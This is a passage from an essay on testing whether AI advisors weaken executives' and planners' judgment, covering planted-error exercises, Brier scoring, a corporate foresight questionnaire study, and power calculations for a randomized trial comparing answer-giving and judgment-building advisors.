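| Detection of planted errors | Review 20 recommendations, two of which contain a serious mistake | Bad advice would reach the board |
| A new kind of problem, months later | Find the weak assumptions in a hospital's plan for a new wing, without AI | The planners haven't learned to question unfamiliar plans |

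A growing gap between performance with and without the AI doesn't necessarily mean that planners are losing skill. Suppose they score 60 alone and 75 with the advisor, and after an upgrade they score 60 alone and 90 with it. The gap has doubled only because the advisor improved.

Trattner (2026) proposes a way to test people who check facts with AI in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, and shows why the comparison group matters. In an invented example, people who practiced with or without AI later get 70% of new questions right on their own, while people who didn't practice get 60%. Having the AI at hand adds another 20 points. The AI users learned something, but no more than they would have by practicing alone. Trattner calls this "verification on loan" because the extra 20 points disappear without the AI. If the port's planners would otherwise make their own forecasts, the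 fair comparison is with unaided practice.

When the port plants errors, it also has to count how much good advice the planners reject, since a planner who rejects all 20 recommendations catches both mistakes. The errors should be rare, because frequent ones would put people on guard. They belong in fictional cases, never in a real board paper. But rare errors give little data. If five planners see two errors each and catch six of the ten, their true detection rate could be from about 26% to 88%. The port would have to repeat the exercise for several years to learn much about its own team.

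Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days before the later test, and longer for professional work. The questions must be new, so nobody can answer from memory. A forecast for another port would show whether planners can apply what they know to a similar case, and one for the hospital would show whether they have learned something more general. Experts could grade the answers without knowing which kind of help each planner had.

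Companies could also track how much of their work people leave to AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes estimating how many steps a person would have needed without AI, then calculating what fraction the AI saved. If a traffic forecast takes 20 steps by hand and a planner using AI does 5, the score is 0.75. People with higher scores tended to understand the task less well. A rising score could be an early warning of harm, but it isn't proof.

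### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are the easiest part to grade. A planner's Brier score is the average squared gap between forecasts and results, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a planner gives an 80% chance that the big shipping line will renew its contract by June 30. That forecast scores 0.04 if the line renews and 0.64 if it doesn't.

A single forecast is very weak evidence of skill. Suppose the true chance of renewal is 60%, and another planner forecasts 60%. That planner has the better forecast but gets the worse score whenever the line renews, which is 60% of the time. If both planners made similar forecasts about 50 unrelated events, the better forecaster would be ahead about 90% of the time. The port therefore needs dozens of questions that resolve within months, such as quarterly volumes, fee changes and contract renewals. The Kickstarter projects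 suited a forecasting test for the same reason.

### Measuring a whole organization

The Brier score measures only predictive foresight. Organizational foresight capacity is harder to score. *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) measured it with a questionnaire and compared the results with how firms did seven years later. Thirty-five items cover how a firm notices change (perceiving), works out what it means (prospecting) and tries out responses (probing). Another 10 cover how complex and volatile the firm's surroundings are, which determines how much foresight it needs.

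The researchers average the answers in each category and convert each average to a level from 1 to 4. A firm's foresight maturity is its lowest level across perceiving, prospecting and probing, because the researchers assume that the weakest of the three limits the firm's foresight. If the port is at level 3 for perceiving and probing but level 2 for prospecting, its maturity is 2. A firm's need for foresight is the higher of its levels for complexity and volatility. If the port's market is at level 2 for complexity and level 4 for volatility, its need is 4.

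Firms whose maturity matches their need are "vigilant", those one level short are "vulnerable", and those two or more levels short, like the port, are "in danger". Firms with more foresight than they need are "neurotic".

In 2008 the researchers got usable answers from 83 large European firms, of which 36% were vigilant. They later found 2015 profit figures for 70 of the firms and market values for 42. Vigilant firms made up 63% of those in the top fifth of their industry for profitability, but only 24% of those in the bottom fifth. Vigilant firms had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 12% overall, and their market value had grown by 75%, compared with 25% overall.

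These results can't show that foresight caused the success. The researchers didn't assign firms to be vigilant or control for research spending, investment, ownership or past performance. The 63% represents only ten firms, and the researchers counted any difference of more than 15% as significant instead of using ordinary significance tests.

In 2008, the most profitable firms were less well prepared than the least profitable ones. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that well-run firms are good at both foresight and making money. But many vigilant firms may have been having an unusually bad year when the study began, in which case some would have recovered anyway. Rohrbeck and Kum claim strong evidence that foresight improves performance, though they accept that their case studies of individual firms can't establish causation.

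The questionnaire has another problem for firms that use AI. A manager could truthfully agree with the item about the company scanning its technological environment even if an AI does all the scanning and nobody reads the results. To check, the port could turn the advisor off for an exercise and put an early warning, such as a rival's unusual land purchase, in a folder of ordinary news. It could then record whether anyone notices the warning, whether it reaches the board, and whether the board changes its plans.

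### A trial of three kinds of help

A randomized trial could separate the advisor's effect from other differences between firms. Researchers would recruit firms with five executives each and randomly assign each firm to an answer-giving advisor, a judgment-building advisor or no AI. They would assign whole firms because executives who work together would share what their advisors told them.

Both advisors would run on the same model. One would recommend an action immediately, while the other would first ask for the team's forecast and set out the evidence. The group without AI would study the same cases for the same amount of time. After a year of monthly cases, all the executives would take the tests with planted errors, and those with an advisor would also take the tests that use it. Six months later, they would all face a new kind of problem alone. The main comparison would be between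 the two advisor groups on that final test.

To work out how many people the trial needs, the researchers must first choose the smallest effect worth detecting. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is usually considered small. If executives' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a difference of 3 points. It makes sense to plan for a small effect, because Liu and colleagues measured the 6-point gap in their better-controlled fractions experiment minutes after removing the AI, and it might have shrunk over the following months.

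The 5% significance level means that if the advisors were equally good, the trial would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size, here 80%. The number of people needed in each group, or arm, is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level, 0.84 from the 80% power, and *d* is the effect size. For a *d* of 0.2, that gives 392 people.

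This formula assumes that the people are unrelated, but executives in one firm share customers, habits and training. The intraclass correlation is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between firms. At 0, colleagues are no more alike than strangers, and at 1 they all score the same. With *m* executives per firm and an intraclass correlation of *ρ*, the sample must grow by a factor of

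1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With five executives per firm and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. Each arm then needs about 706 people, or 141 firms, so the whole trial needs 423 firms. Testing ten executives per firm would only reduce this to about 110 firms per arm.

These numbers are for one main comparison. Comparing all three arms with one another while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% would raise the requirement to about 188 firms per arm, using a standard correction.

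If the trial finds no significant difference, that won't prove the advisors are equally good. The researchers would have to say in advance what difference is too small to matter. If they chose 0.2 standard deviations, they could declare the advisors equivalent only if the measured difference was below about 0.08.

Executives in the group without AI may also use chatbots anyway, as 35% of the corresponding group did in Shen and Tamkin's first trial run. If a third of these executives effectively had an answer-giving advisor, a true effect of 0.2 would appear as 0.13, and the trial would need more than twice as many people to detect it. Supervision can prevent AI use during the tests, but not throughout a year of executives' ordinary work.

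### Cost, slow results and new models

If each of the 2,115 executives spends 25 hours on the trial and an hour is worth $200, their time alone costs about $10.6 million. No single port would pay for that, though a government or a group of large companies might.

Testing executives at the start would reduce the number of firms needed. If their starting scores had a correlation of 0.6 with their final ones, adjusting for the starting scores could cut the requirement to about 90 firms per arm. The researchers could also look only for effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more, which would take about 35 firms per arm, but they might then miss a small loss that matters over many years.

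Some firms will quit. If a fifth do, the researchers would have to recruit about 176 per arm to end up with 141. Losses also bias the result if, for example, busy executives abandon the judgment-building advisor because it takes too much effort, leaving only the keenest. Trattner recommends analyzing everyone in the group they started in. The researchers should therefore try to test executives who stopped using their advisor, and report how the conclusions would change if those they couldn't reach had done badly.

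The trial would end long before anyone knew whether the firms' strategies had worked, so it would have to test executives with forecasts, planted errors and unfamiliar cases. Nobody has shown that executives who do well on these tests go on to run better companies. The researchers could ask for permission to follow the firms' accounts for another seven years, as Rohrbeck and Kum did. Profits depend on so many other things that the accounts might not reveal a difference between the advisors, but they could show whether firms with higher test scores later did better.

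AI models will also change during the 18 months. Keeping one version throughout would make the comparison clean, but by the end the results would describe a model that few companies still use, and the vendor might withdraw it sooner. The researchers could instead upgrade both advisors on the same day and save every version, its instructions and its replies. The trial would then compare two ways of giving advice across several models. Before each upgrade, the researchers could run a short test of the new model's replies, like the tests in HumanAgencyBench, to check that one advisor still recommends immediately and the other still waits for the team's forecast.
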